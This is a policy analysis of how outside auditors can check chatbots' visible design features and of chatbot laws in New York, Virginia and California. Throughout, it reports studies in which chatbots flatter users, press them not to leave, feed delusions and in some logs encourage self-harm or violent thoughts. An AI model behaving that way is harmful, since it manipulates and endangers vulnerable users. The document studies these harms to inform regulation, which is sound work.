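# Auditing AI chatbots by the design features users can see

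## What an outside audit of a chatbot examines, and what a proxy for harm must do

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help with writing, research and advice. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI are marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. People confide in both kinds. Both run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text they receive.

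Over the past few years, journalists, clinicians and researchers have linked long conversations with chatbots to emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people, delusions and, in some cases, suicide. Lawmakers have begun to respond. New York passed the first rules specific to chatbots in 2025, and JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, advised aiming new laws at design features. A design feature is something the maker chose to build into a product and that a user or tester can observe, such as a memory of earlier conversations or a daily reward for logging in. In an outside audit, testers check for these features methodically, using the product as an ordinary user would, without the company's data or cooperation.

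An outside audit can assess only the parts of the product that appear on the user's screen. Its findings are relevant to safety only to the extent that these visible features track harm, which is a separate and harder question.

### The layers of a chatbot product

Suppose someone types "good night" into a companion app. The app sends the message and the user's account details to the company's servers. Routing software selects a version of the model, and the choice may depend on the user's subscription or an experiment the company is running. Other software then assembles the text the model will receive. This text starts with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions about tone, character and forbidden subjects and which the user normally never sees. It then includes any facts saved from earlier conversations, followed by the current conversation. The model computes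 a reply from all of this, sometimes using a web search or another tool. Filters may change or block the reply before the app displays it. If the user stays away, a scheduler may send a notification the next morning.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divide the path of a single request into nine layers, from the text box to the formatted answer, and note how much an outsider can control or observe each one. They could hold some layers steady by sending identical text, switching off memory and disabling tools. They could not observe the exact model version behind an answer or the system that queues and batches requests, and they could not rule out undisclosed routing, even with every account on the same subscription. They could only approximate the system prompts from publicly circulating copies, which may be incomplete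 or outdated.

Their list covers nothing after the reply appears on the screen. For products that people return to every day, it also needs to include notifications and payment.

| Layer | What it does | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Generates the text of replies | The replies; not the weights, the training data or the exact version |
| Hidden instructions | Set tone, character and limits before the user's first word | Only their effects on replies |
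| Routing and settings | Select a model version and how it runs | At most a model name in a menu |
| Memory store | Keeps facts from earlier conversations for later use | Whatever list the product shows, and any use of the facts in replies |
| Tools and ranking | Fetch and order products, sources or characters | The results and any label on them; not the criteria |
| Interface | Presents buttons, defaults, avatars and rewards | Everything, for the account under test |
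| Notifications | Reach the user outside the app | Everything that arrives |
| Payment | Puts features behind subscriptions or in-app currency | Prices at once; the paid features after paying |

Researchers often test chatbots through an API, the connection that lets a developer's software send text to a model directly. This is cheap and quick, but it bypasses much of what the table lists. Wang and colleagues got different scores when they asked the same questions in the app and through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's responses to delusional users also differed between the two. In this report, an outside audit therefore means one done through the app.

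In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). One researcher followed a three-round script on a factory-reset phone and recorded the screen. In the first round, the researcher opened an account and created a character. In the second, they went through every free feature and setting. In the third, they bought in-app currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and then went through the steps for cancelling. The team also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted which notifications came, and reopened it. Two people independently annotated each app's recordings from the second and third rounds, then compared notes. The result is an inventory of what the apps contain. Rauh and colleagues point out that a walk-through does not test how users respond.

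### Switches and tendencies

Some features are either present or absent, such as login streaks, notifications and a stored file of facts about the user. Replika, for example, rewards users who log in on consecutive days, according to *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a catalogue by Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group in Washington. One tester can determine in an afternoon whether an app has such a feature, and the next tester will nearly always agree.

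Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, so it has to be measured as a rate. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that, in the logs of people who had gone through such spirals, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages credited the user with some grand significance and 3.6% claimed that other people admired the user. Most messages contained neither kind of flattery, so a tester who read only a handful could come away reassured.

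Tendencies also build up over a conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a test that scores conversations with five user turns, locates the sentence in which each sycophancy failure shows most clearly. Only 6% of the failures fall in the chatbot's first reply, compared with 20% if they were spread evenly, and between 57% and 63% fall in the last two replies, compared with 40%. The most severe failures come later still, with 1% in the first reply. Humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings, follow a similar pattern. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) studied 14 of these behaviours and found that, for nine of them, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn.

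Test designers have been slow to account for this. According to *SPINE* (2026), earlier work on sycophancy relied mostly on single replies or short exchanges of rebuttals. *SPINE* runs conversations of up to 25 turns and bases each new challenge on the chatbot's last answer. *DelusionEval* (2026) describes the same gap in mental-health testing, where most evaluations grade one piece of advice at a time.

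A small sample of conversations can also miss a behaviour. If it turns up in 5% of conversations, a tester who holds ten will miss it about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and needs 59 for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One sighting shows that the behaviour is possible but is little evidence of how common it is. Graders must also decide which replies count as showing the behaviour. When Kirgis and colleagues had two research assistants grade every reply for behaviours such as sycophancy and escalation, the pair's scores correlated at only 0.41.

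A dark pattern is a design that steers users against their own interest by manipulating the information or choices in front of them. Dark patterns used to be a matter of visible layout, such as the size of a button or a box already ticked. Joshi and colleagues argue that in a chatbot they can emerge from generated text without anyone intending them, as when the chatbot flatters a user in a sentence nobody at the company wrote. They still attribute these tendencies to design, because companies choose the training data, the goals of fine-tuning and the system prompt, and because platforms differ in which patterns they exhibit. That seems right for assigning responsibility, but it does not make a tendency any easier to observe, so inspectors will have trouble applying a rule that treats sycophancy like a login streak.

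### Four groups of features

The features that matter most for emotional and relational harm fall into four groups. Nearly all of these features have both a switch side and a tendency side.

**Memory.** A chatbot with memory across conversations stores facts from earlier conversations and uses them in later ones. This is different from the context window, the text a model can take in at one time, which lets any chatbot refer back to something the user wrote ten minutes ago. *Concepts in AI Governance* (Berrick and Gray, 2025), a brief for the Future of Privacy Forum, collects the companies' own descriptions of memory. Meta's assistant can pick up from a chat about breakfast that the user is vegan and apply this to later recipes. ChatGPT draws on both saved memories and recent conversations, so a tester who inspects only the saved memories misses part of the mechanism.

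A chatbot either has a memory or it doesn't, but how often it brings up a user's divorce, and to what end, is a tendency. Deletion is harder to verify than either. The Future of Privacy Forum's *“Personality vs. Personalization” in AI Systems* recommends testing whether a chatbot has removed a memory or is only suppressing it for a while, which can look identical from outside for weeks. Sometimes users can't even see the list of memories. When one of Rauh and colleagues' annotators clicked through to see the memories that Paradot had announced, the app showed an offer to upgrade.

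**Notifications and farewell pressure** both act on a person who is away or about to leave. Notifications are easy to audit because the tester only has to wait. The tester can also see incentives to turn them on, such as the in-app currency that Linky and Paradot give users for doing so. Farewell pressure means messages that discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye. When Rauh and colleagues' tester announced a plan to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's reply included "Wait, please don't go!" That was one message to one tester, and it would take many goodbyes to learn whether Nomi usually responds this way. Layout can also pressure users to stay. Joshi and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT reminder to take a break in which "keep chatting" is a large black button and the way out is small text reading "This was helpful".

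**Persona.** A persona is the consistent character a chatbot presents, including a name, emotions, opinions or a claimed relationship with the user. Berrick and Gray separate persona ("personality") from memory ("personalization"), arguing that a humanlike manner carries its own risks even in a product that remembers nothing. Some parts of a persona are fixed and visible. For example, Paradot gives its characters jobs and home cities, and Replika's avatar keeps a diary of what it supposedly did while the user was away.

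The rest appears in conversation, and its source is not always clear. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of humanlike presentation across the five apps. They attributed 67 to the interface and 84 to text or images from the model, and could not determine the source of the remaining 20. The difference hardly matters to a user, but a regulator who orders a change needs to know whether the interface or the model has to change.

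**Hidden ranking** means ordering or selecting what users see (characters, products, sources, suggestions) without disclosing the criteria or the payments behind it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT's shopping suggestions, where a user cannot tell whether a product appeared because of stored preferences, ordinary search results, an affiliate deal, or commercial incentives in training or ranking.

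An auditor is in much the same position. Repeating a query from several accounts will show whether the order changes, but many different rules could produce the same order. The auditor can see that there is no label, statement of criteria or mention of payment, so the observable feature in this group is the missing disclosure rather than the ranking rule. Even if the company publishes its criteria, an outsider has little means of checking that the software follows them.

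### What a proxy must do

A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for something hard to observe. Regulators look for one here because harm from chatbots is difficult to measure. Severe cases are rare relative to use. Wang and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, while JCOTS cites a New York Times tally of just over 50 psychological crises linked to chatbots, which is surely an undercount but still small. The damage can take weeks or months to develop, and it happens in private conversations whose logs the company holds. It also has many causes, since the person may have been ill, bereaved or isolated before the first message. Proving harm for each product would take a long time, but an inspector can check for login streaks within a week.

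A design feature works as a proxy for harm only if it is present where there is harm and absent where there isn't. If a regulator wants to ban the feature rather than just treat it as a warning sign, removing it must also reduce the harm.

To illustrate the first two conditions, suppose that 20 of 200 chatbot products harm a significant number of their users. An auditor checks all 200 for one feature and finds it in 18 of the harmful products and 90 of the other 180.

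| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| Feature absent | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful products that have the feature, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless products that lack it, here 90 out of 180, or 50%. Despite the high sensitivity, only 18 of the 108 products the auditor flagged (about 17%) are harmful, and the other 90 are false alarms.

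The reason is that few products are harmful. Before the audit, the odds that a given product was harmful were 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Finding the feature multiplies those odds by 1.8, which is the rate at which harmful products have the feature (0.9) divided by the rate at which harmless ones do (0.5). The new odds are 1 to 5, or the same 17%. Higher specificity would raise that percentage a great deal. If only 18 of the 180 harmless products had the feature, a specificity of 90%, the auditor would flag 36 products and half of them would be harmful.

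The original result has some value for deciding which products to examine first, because a regulator who set aside the 92 products without the feature would miss only 2 harmful ones. It would be indefensible, however, to use the result as grounds for a fine.

A feature that every product has cannot distinguish harmful products from harmless ones. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. The auditor flags all 200 products and learns only what was already known, that 10% of them are harmful. Round-the-clock availability is nearly universal among chatbots, and some degree of sycophancy may be too.

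None of these figures shows what would happen if the feature were removed. Nicotine stains on the fingers are a fair sign of raised lung-cancer risk, but scrubbing them off doesn't reduce that risk. Suppose the feature in the example is a login streak, but the harm comes from a model that goes along with users' delusions. Companies that chase engagement might tend to ship both. The table could then have exactly the same numbers, and banning streaks would leave the 18 products as harmful as before. The regulator would also lose a usable warning sign, because the harmful products would then look like the rest.

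Differences between users can also make a design feature look harmful when it isn't. If lonely people prefer chatbots with a warm persona, and fare worse whichever chatbot they use, then harm will be more common among users of warm chatbots even if the persona has no effect.

A feature can also cause harm without being useful for screening. If all 200 products have it, it can't help distinguish the more harmful ones from the less harmful, but removing it from all of them could still reduce harm. Evidence that a feature works as a screen is therefore different from evidence that it should be banned, and many arguments about chatbot rules confuse the two.

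Testing the effect of removing a feature requires changing that feature while holding everything else constant. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) does this in a mathematical model. The simulated user is an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and the researchers vary whether and how strongly the chatbot is sycophantic, so any change in the user's slide into false belief must come from the sycophancy. The result shows that sycophancy can cause such spirals in principle, even in someone who reasons without error. Measuring how much it contributes among real users, who have other troubles and other sources of advice, requires experiments that give similar people the same chatbot with and without the feature. Even a good experiment shows only the effect of the removal it tested, and a company ordered to drop one feature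 can replace it with another.

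## The case for regulating visible features

JCOTS, the Virginia commission, concedes that there is little evidence yet that particular design features cause emotional and relational harm across a population, but it still advises the state's legislature to regulate them. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. The law forbids twelve kinds of "unsafe" chatbot feature unless the company has established that the user is an adult. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored it. Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*.

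### Acting before the outcome studies arrive

JCOTS takes its main lesson from social media. A 2019 review of more than 80 systematic reviews, meta-analyses and key studies found only a small negative correlation between adolescents' use of digital technology and their well-being, and most of the research was weak. Its author and colleagues later told the British government that extreme harm to some children still justified a response. They noted that governments had changed the rules for other unsafe products on the basis of documented harm to individuals.

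American states began passing laws specifically on social media only in the last three years. JCOTS argues that until then, the companies' voluntary commitments did little, and the public learned how the platforms performed mainly from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits. Good studies take years, and the companies hold much of the data that would speed them up.

Rules on visible features would avoid part of this problem. An attorney general's investigator could compile the same kind of inventory that Rauh and colleagues made of five companion apps, and would not have to ask the companies for anything.

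The comparison with social media is a good argument against waiting, but a weaker one for regulating features in particular, since requiring operators to report incidents or open their data to researchers would also end the wait. JCOTS wants those requirements as well. Operators would file risk assessments and report adverse incidents, and after a year JCOTS would assess what the state had learned. But a year of reports will not show whether a restriction reduced harm unless someone counted incidents before the restriction took effect.

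### What the makers control

A company can also change its chatbot's features. JCOTS argues that design contributes to the risks whether or not anyone meant to manipulate users. It cites the Center for Democracy & Technology, which makes the same point about generated text in its catalogue of 37 dark patterns. On this view, a company that has trained a chatbot to be warm and engaging cannot treat the chatbot's declarations of love as an accident.

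Companies have already restricted some of these features for minors. Google has safeguards meant to stop its chatbot from simulating intimacy with minors, expressing personal needs to them or acting as their companion. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors in 2025. OpenAI uses a model to predict users' ages from their behaviour, and gives those predicted to be under 18 a more limited version of ChatGPT. JCOTS infers that such safeguards are technically feasible and that governments could require them.

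That seems right for a setting such as open-ended chat, which a company can remove. It proves less for other settings, because the companies disclose little about how well their safeguards work. Common Sense Media still rates these chatbots "high risk" or "unacceptable risk". A company can easily instruct a model not to act as a friend, but the model may not follow that instruction forty messages into a conversation.

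### Why the "companion" label misses most use

Many of this year's state bills cover only companion chatbots. JCOTS thinks this is a mistake, because people use general-purpose chatbots for the same purposes. In a Pew Research Center survey, 59% of American teenagers said they used ChatGPT and 9% said they used Character.AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

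Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet supporting the New York bill, describes how teenagers move from using chatbots for schoolwork to discussing personal matters with them. By then, they are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend.

The companion label is of some use as a guide to risk. JCOTS cites a test that simulated adolescent health emergencies on 25 chatbots. The general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, and the companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. But far more people use general-purpose chatbots, and that outweighs their better performance. If 100 people each brought one emergency to a chatbot, 95 of them to a general-purpose product and 5 to a companion, these rates imply that up to 19 of the first group would get an inappropriate response, compared with about 4 of the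 second. The figures come from different populations, so this is only a rough estimate, but a law confined to companions would plausibly cover the worst products and miss most of the bad responses.

Virginia's legislature considered two bills this year, one with a narrow definition of chatbots and one with a broad definition. HB 635 covered chatbots that simulate a sustained humanlike relationship by retaining earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. SB 796 covered almost any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, if its operator had at least 500,000 monthly users. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) recommends defining the category to include all AI chatbots and distinguishing among them by their features.

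### Virginia's table of features and harms

JCOTS sets out seven features and the risks it associates with each.

| Design feature | Associated risks |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Delusional spirals; displacement of human relationships; encouragement of self-harm or violence |
| Prolonged conversation and constant availability | Dependence; displacement of human relationships |
| Hallucination (confident false statements) | Delusional spirals; abuse or trauma |
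| Intermittent rewards, such as login streaks | Dependence; manipulation |
| Humanlike design | Delusional spirals; dependence; displacement of human relationships; manipulation; abuse or trauma |
| Weak means of leaving | Dependence; manipulation |
| Personalization from long-term memory | Displacement of human relationships; manipulation; abuse or trauma |

The evidence behind the table is uneven. Some of it comes from more than 390,000 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long use of chatbots. When these users wrote of suicidal thoughts, the chatbots argued against self-harm in only 56.4% of cases and facilitated or encouraged it in almost 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged them a third of the time. Because everyone in the sample reported harm, the logs don't show how often chatbots behave the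 same way in conversations that end well, and specificity can't be calculated without that rate.

JCOTS also cites an experiment, which is better evidence of cause. Researchers assigned a representative sample of 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those who received uncritical affirmation reported that their later interactions with other people took more effort and were less satisfying. This supports the link between sycophancy and displacement, although lower satisfaction is far less serious than the crises that prompted the legislation.

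A law could not remove every feature in the table. JCOTS describes hallucination as intrinsic to the technology, and around-the-clock availability is part of what people find useful. JCOTS also calls design features a double-edged sword, because a follow-up question can help someone learn to use a chatbot or draw them into a conversation that lasts for hours.

Perhaps for this reason, JCOTS mostly proposes defaults, while New York has imposed bans. Under the policy options JCOTS lists to "target design features", every user would get a visible notice that the chatbot is not human, a reminder to take a break every two hours, a summary of time spent and an easy way to exit. The default model would limit sycophancy, avoid humanlike language such as personal pronouns, and be incapable of romantic or sexual conversation. Adults could create an account to unlock these "intimate functionalities".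 On minors' accounts, they would be off and the chatbot would keep nothing between chats, unless a parent loosened the settings.

JCOTS applies the same logic to exemptions. State laws usually exempt chatbots by purpose, such as customer service. JCOTS would consider exempting an operator that has shown through a risk assessment that its safeguards work, or a chatbot whose structure limits the risk. Its two examples of such a chatbot are one that nobody can use for more than three hours continuously and one that cannot resume an earlier conversation with its memory intact. An outsider could verify either limit in a day or two, and a company that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason to build the safer product. But the JCOTS report cites no study to support the three-hour limit, and a chatbot without memory of earlier conversations can still encourage a delusion in a single long evening.

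### New York's S9051B

The signed law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to any "covered AI companion", meaning a generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses to users. Despite the name, a product does not have to be sold as a companion to be covered. ChatGPT and its competitors therefore appear to be covered, although no court had ruled on this when Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reviewed the text.

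There are three exemptions. The first covers chatbots for customer service and product information, and the second covers those for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". Both apply only if the chatbot cannot respond on other topics, so a coding assistant that will also discuss a user's bad day does not qualify. The third covers systems that a business uses internally.

An operator may offer the listed features only if it does not know the user to be a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user is not one. An adult who has not gone through a check must therefore get the same restricted chatbot as a child. Until the state's rules on age checks are in effect, the operator may accept a user's stated age only when the user claims to be under 18. The operator must offer more than one method of checking age, including one that does not require government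 identification or that keeps the user anonymous to the operator. It must delete the information after the check unless another law requires it to be kept.

The twelve categories differ a good deal in what an inspector would have to do to check them.

| Clause | Prohibited feature | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels human emotions | Tendency |
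| (b) | Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Tendency |
| (c) | Personal opinions or emotional appeals, prompted or not | Tendency |
| (d) | Flattery or sycophancy | Tendency |
| (e) | Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | Tendency |
| (f) | Using health or personal information learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session | Switch |
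| (g) | Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Tendency |
| (h) | Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, as the attorney general specifies | Depends on the regulation |
| (i) | Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Content |
| (j) | Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | Content |
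| (k) | Optimizing engagement in a way that overrides safety guardrails | Unclear |
| (l) | Sexually explicit material, including child sexual abuse material | Content |

Only clause (f) comes close to regulating a feature that a company can switch on or off. A company can comply by turning memory off, and a tester can check by mentioning a parents' divorce on Monday and seeing whether the chatbot brings it up on Tuesday. The clause restricts only the use of sensitive information, though LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul described it at the signing as a ban on keeping such information. A company could go on storing the information without any outsider knowing.

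Six of the clauses concern tendencies. Some of these also involve a switch, such as a menu that offers the chatbot as a "girlfriend", which a company can remove. Three clauses regulate content, although JCOTS advises states to target design features "rather than content". Clause (k) is the hardest to classify. A tester can see a guardrail fail, but would need to know about training and internal goals to tell whether it failed because the company was optimizing for engagement.

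The law leaves out the features that are easiest to check from outside. It does not mention login streaks, notifications or hidden ranking, and it covers farewell pressure only where the message is an emotional appeal or another of the listed outputs. It is not clear that the attorney general could add login streaks under clause (h), because a streak does not simulate a relationship and need not deceive anyone. One of the best reasons for regulating visible features is that inspectors can check them quickly and cheaply, but that reason applies to rather little of this law, which is the leading example.

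The drafters dealt with the difficulty of measuring tendencies differently, by defining a feature as unsafe if it produces the listed output "at any point" during an interaction. Read literally, this means one flattering reply is enough, so the inspector doesn't have to estimate a rate. But then almost every chatbot on the market is probably in breach, and the test no longer separates the dangerous products from the rest. In practice, the attorney general would make that distinction by choosing whom to sue. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the Future of Privacy Forum has also said it is unclear whether a single unexpected output creates liability.

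New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but the law does not define what counts as a violation. If a chatbot flatters the user in one conversation in a thousand, and minors in New York hold 10,000 conversations with it a day, it flatters them in about ten conversations a day. If each of those is a violation, the maximum penalty grows by $250,000 a day. Virginia's SB 796, by contrast, specified that each day of non-compliance would count separately. New York's attorney general can also seek damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

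Under clause (h), the attorney general can use regulations to cover a feature that replaces a listed one, so long as the new feature simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or deceives minors. With a fixed list, the legislature would have to pass a new act to cover the replacement.

### How the bill changed

The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), the text Gonzalez introduced in January, was stricter in some respects than the signed version. It would have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me". It would also have let injured users sue, whereas the signed version leaves enforcement to the attorney general. If a chatbot had encouraged someone to harm themselves and they did, the court would have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the injury unless the company proved otherwise. That presumption would have eased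 the problem of proving cause.

The signed bill has a broader ban on flattery than the January text, which prohibited flattery only where the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The signed bill also drops the earlier ban on promoting substantial physical harm to other people, which is odd given how often the chatbots in the logs that JCOTS cites encouraged violent thoughts.

Further changes are possible because New York's governor can use chapter amendments to alter bills the legislature has already passed, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). Bot Mutiny noticed that the Senate's website lists an approval memo for S9051B, which might affect the start date, and that one news report gave the date as 1 June 2027. The signed text and Levy's Associated Press report, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with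 kids* (2026), both give 1 January.

### Other states

According to JCOTS, 16 states had passed chatbot legislation by the end of July. Most of these laws require companies to add something to the product, typically a periodic disclosure that the chatbot is not human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The attorney general typically enforces the rules. Many proposals also restrict sexual material, unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors.

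California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was the model for several of them. It covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", as quoted by the law firm FKKS. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm. For minors, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and prevent sexually explicit material. The definition could include general-purpose chatbots, but JCOTS reports concern that the exemptions may exclude mainstream providers. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives secured changes such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games.

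A companion bill, AB 1064, would have kept minors away from chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual interactions, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The test was what a chatbot might do, regardless of its features. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and promised another.

That bill became SB 1119, which Newsom signed in September 2026. Known as "Adam's Law", it is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after interacting with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) lists its main requirements. Some are visible features. By default, a child can use a chatbot for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day, and parents can adjust these limits. Others concern the company's conduct, including risk assessments, crisis protocols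 and independent audits.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that either state's approach could become a model for others next year. She also questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" in New York's list. Industry groups share that doubt and extend it to protected speech. According to Brinsa, California generally requires "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, so an operator whose chatbot behaves harmfully can point to its tests and audits. New York's law makes no such allowance, so the operator has to answer for what the chatbot told the child.

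## The case for a duty of care instead of a list of features

California's "reasonable measures" standard points towards a different kind of law, a duty of care, which is a general legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Such a law requires companies to find and reduce the risks of their products but lets them choose the features. Supporters argue that the harm comes from how a person's relationship with a chatbot develops over weeks or months, and that no single feature accounts for it.

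Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, make the fullest case for a duty of care. They argue that dependence and false beliefs build up across private conversations in which each message may look harmless. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, add that the law usually protects people who can be identified as vulnerable in advance, such as children, but using a chatbot can itself make someone vulnerable. They cite MIT research in which people formed emotional bonds with chatbots without seeking companionship.

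Teo and colleagues also warn that a focus on humanlike features would miss features that humans lack. A companion chatbot never sleeps, never has a bad day and can remember every small thing the user has told it. But constant availability and memory are also design features, and Virginia's JCOTS lists both, so the warning supports a longer list as much as it supports a duty of care.

### Four ways to write a safety rule

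*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) compares three kinds of rule. A design standard specifies what a product must contain or leave out. A result standard specifies an outcome and lets the company decide how to reach it. A process rule requires the company to plan for safety, typically by identifying hazards, choosing controls and checking that they work. A later classification by Coglianese includes the general duty, which makes a company responsible for the ultimate problem without prescribing any steps.

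| Type of rule | Possible chatbot rule | What the regulator needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design standard | No login streaks for minors | Evidence that the feature causes harm | The harm continues by another route |
| Result standard | Crisis information in 95% of simulated suicidal conversations | A result it can measure and a realistic test | Companies build for the test |
| Process rule | A yearly assessment of the risk of dependence, with a plan to reduce it | Enough expertise to judge the plan | Companies produce paperwork and change little |
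| General duty | Reasonable steps against foreseeable harm | Proof of what a careful company would have done | Companies learn what was required only after someone is hurt |

Emissions limits for cars are a well-known result standard. Volkswagen met them in the laboratory by using software that recognised the test. Nimonik's *The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations* uses this case to show how such standards can backfire.

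Real laws mix these types. New York's S9051B reads like a list of design standards, but its ban on flattery is closer to a result standard because it specifies what the chatbot's replies must not contain and lets the company decide how to comply.

Coglianese and Lazer studied food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, and concluded that process rules can work well where companies differ a lot and results are hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for chatbots. A companion app that sells romantic avatars has different hazards from a homework assistant, and the harm is rare, slow and private. But process rules give the regulator a heavy workload, because it has to intervene at several stages and judge whether a company's management is good without an agreed definition of good management.

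A company might satisfy a process rule by filing an excellent risk assessment and still breach its duty of care by acting carelessly. It might also skip the assessment and hurt nobody. Most current proposals therefore combine a duty of care with a process rule.

### Limits, relationships and accountability

Fraser and colleagues sort existing measures into three kinds. Access and content limits, which they call "locks and blocks", keep children away from a product or stop it from producing material such as encouragement of suicide. Relational measures address unhealthy patterns between user and chatbot. Accountability measures make the company answer to someone outside it. They compare four regimes, including New York's 2025 law but not S9051B.

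| | New York (2025) and California | OpenAI's own policies | Australia's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and content limits | Protocols for suicidal users; no age checks | Age prediction and content limits | Age checks or content safeguards, depending on risk |
| Relational measures | Reminders that the chatbot is not human | Moving distressed users to safer models; alerts to parents | Few |
| Accountability | Lawsuits; annual reports in California | Little from outside | Complaints, annual reports and mandatory safety staff |

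Reminders that a chatbot is a machine are easy to add and may help some people. But many users already know this and become attached anyway, so Fraser and colleagues don't expect reminders to reduce dependence much.

They consider OpenAI's policies the most advanced on relationships. The company instructs ChatGPT to respect users' ties to other people, avoid affirming unfounded beliefs and pay attention to indirect signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI also treats emotional reliance on the chatbot as a risk in its own right. When its systems detect severe distress, they can switch the user to a less emotive model. The company can alert parents if a child is in acute distress, and has proposed involving emergency services if the parents cannot intervene.

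All of this depends on detection, which OpenAI admits is the bottleneck. Fraser and colleagues cite its estimate that about 0.15% of ChatGPT use involves suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same share applies to 800 million users, that is about 1.2 million people. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake, so nearly nine in ten alerts would be false. That may be acceptable if an alert switches the user to a calmer model, but hardly if it leads to a call to the police.

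OpenAI's experience also shows that removing features can distress users. When OpenAI toned down ChatGPT's emotional manner, users protested and some reported a sense of loss. Replika's users had reacted similarly. OpenAI then restored the intimacy features and strengthened its safeguards. A legal ban on a persona could distress many users at once, whereas a company under a duty of care would arguably have to plan for that distress.

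Nobody outside OpenAI can enforce its policies, and they do not always work. In October 2026, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" because it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

Fraser and colleagues want future laws to combine all three kinds of measure and add an open-ended duty of care. Their reason is the imbalance of power between companies and users. A company can change or withdraw a chatbot that someone has come to rely on, and it profits from that reliance. In many areas of law, including employment and consumer law, people who benefit from others' reliance owe them greater duties.

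Fraser and colleagues fear that lawmakers will reduce the duty of care to a list of specific requirements. Britain planned to impose a broad duty on online platforms, but under pressure for legal certainty it adopted fairly specific rules, and companies that follow them are protected from liability. Under their proposal, a company could not meet its duty just by completing a checklist. Fraser and colleagues suggest that courts could limit the duty through established ideas such as reasonableness, but they leave the details, which are most of what a company or a judge would need, to future work.

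### Australia's code and its new duty

Fraser and colleagues prefer Australia's regime to the others they compare. Their paper discloses that Ciriello has an honorary advisory role with the country's eSafety Commissioner. Industry drafted the Australian code, and the Commissioner approves and enforces it, with penalties of up to A$49.9 million. The code dates from 2025 and covers pornography sites and file-hosting services as well as chatbots.

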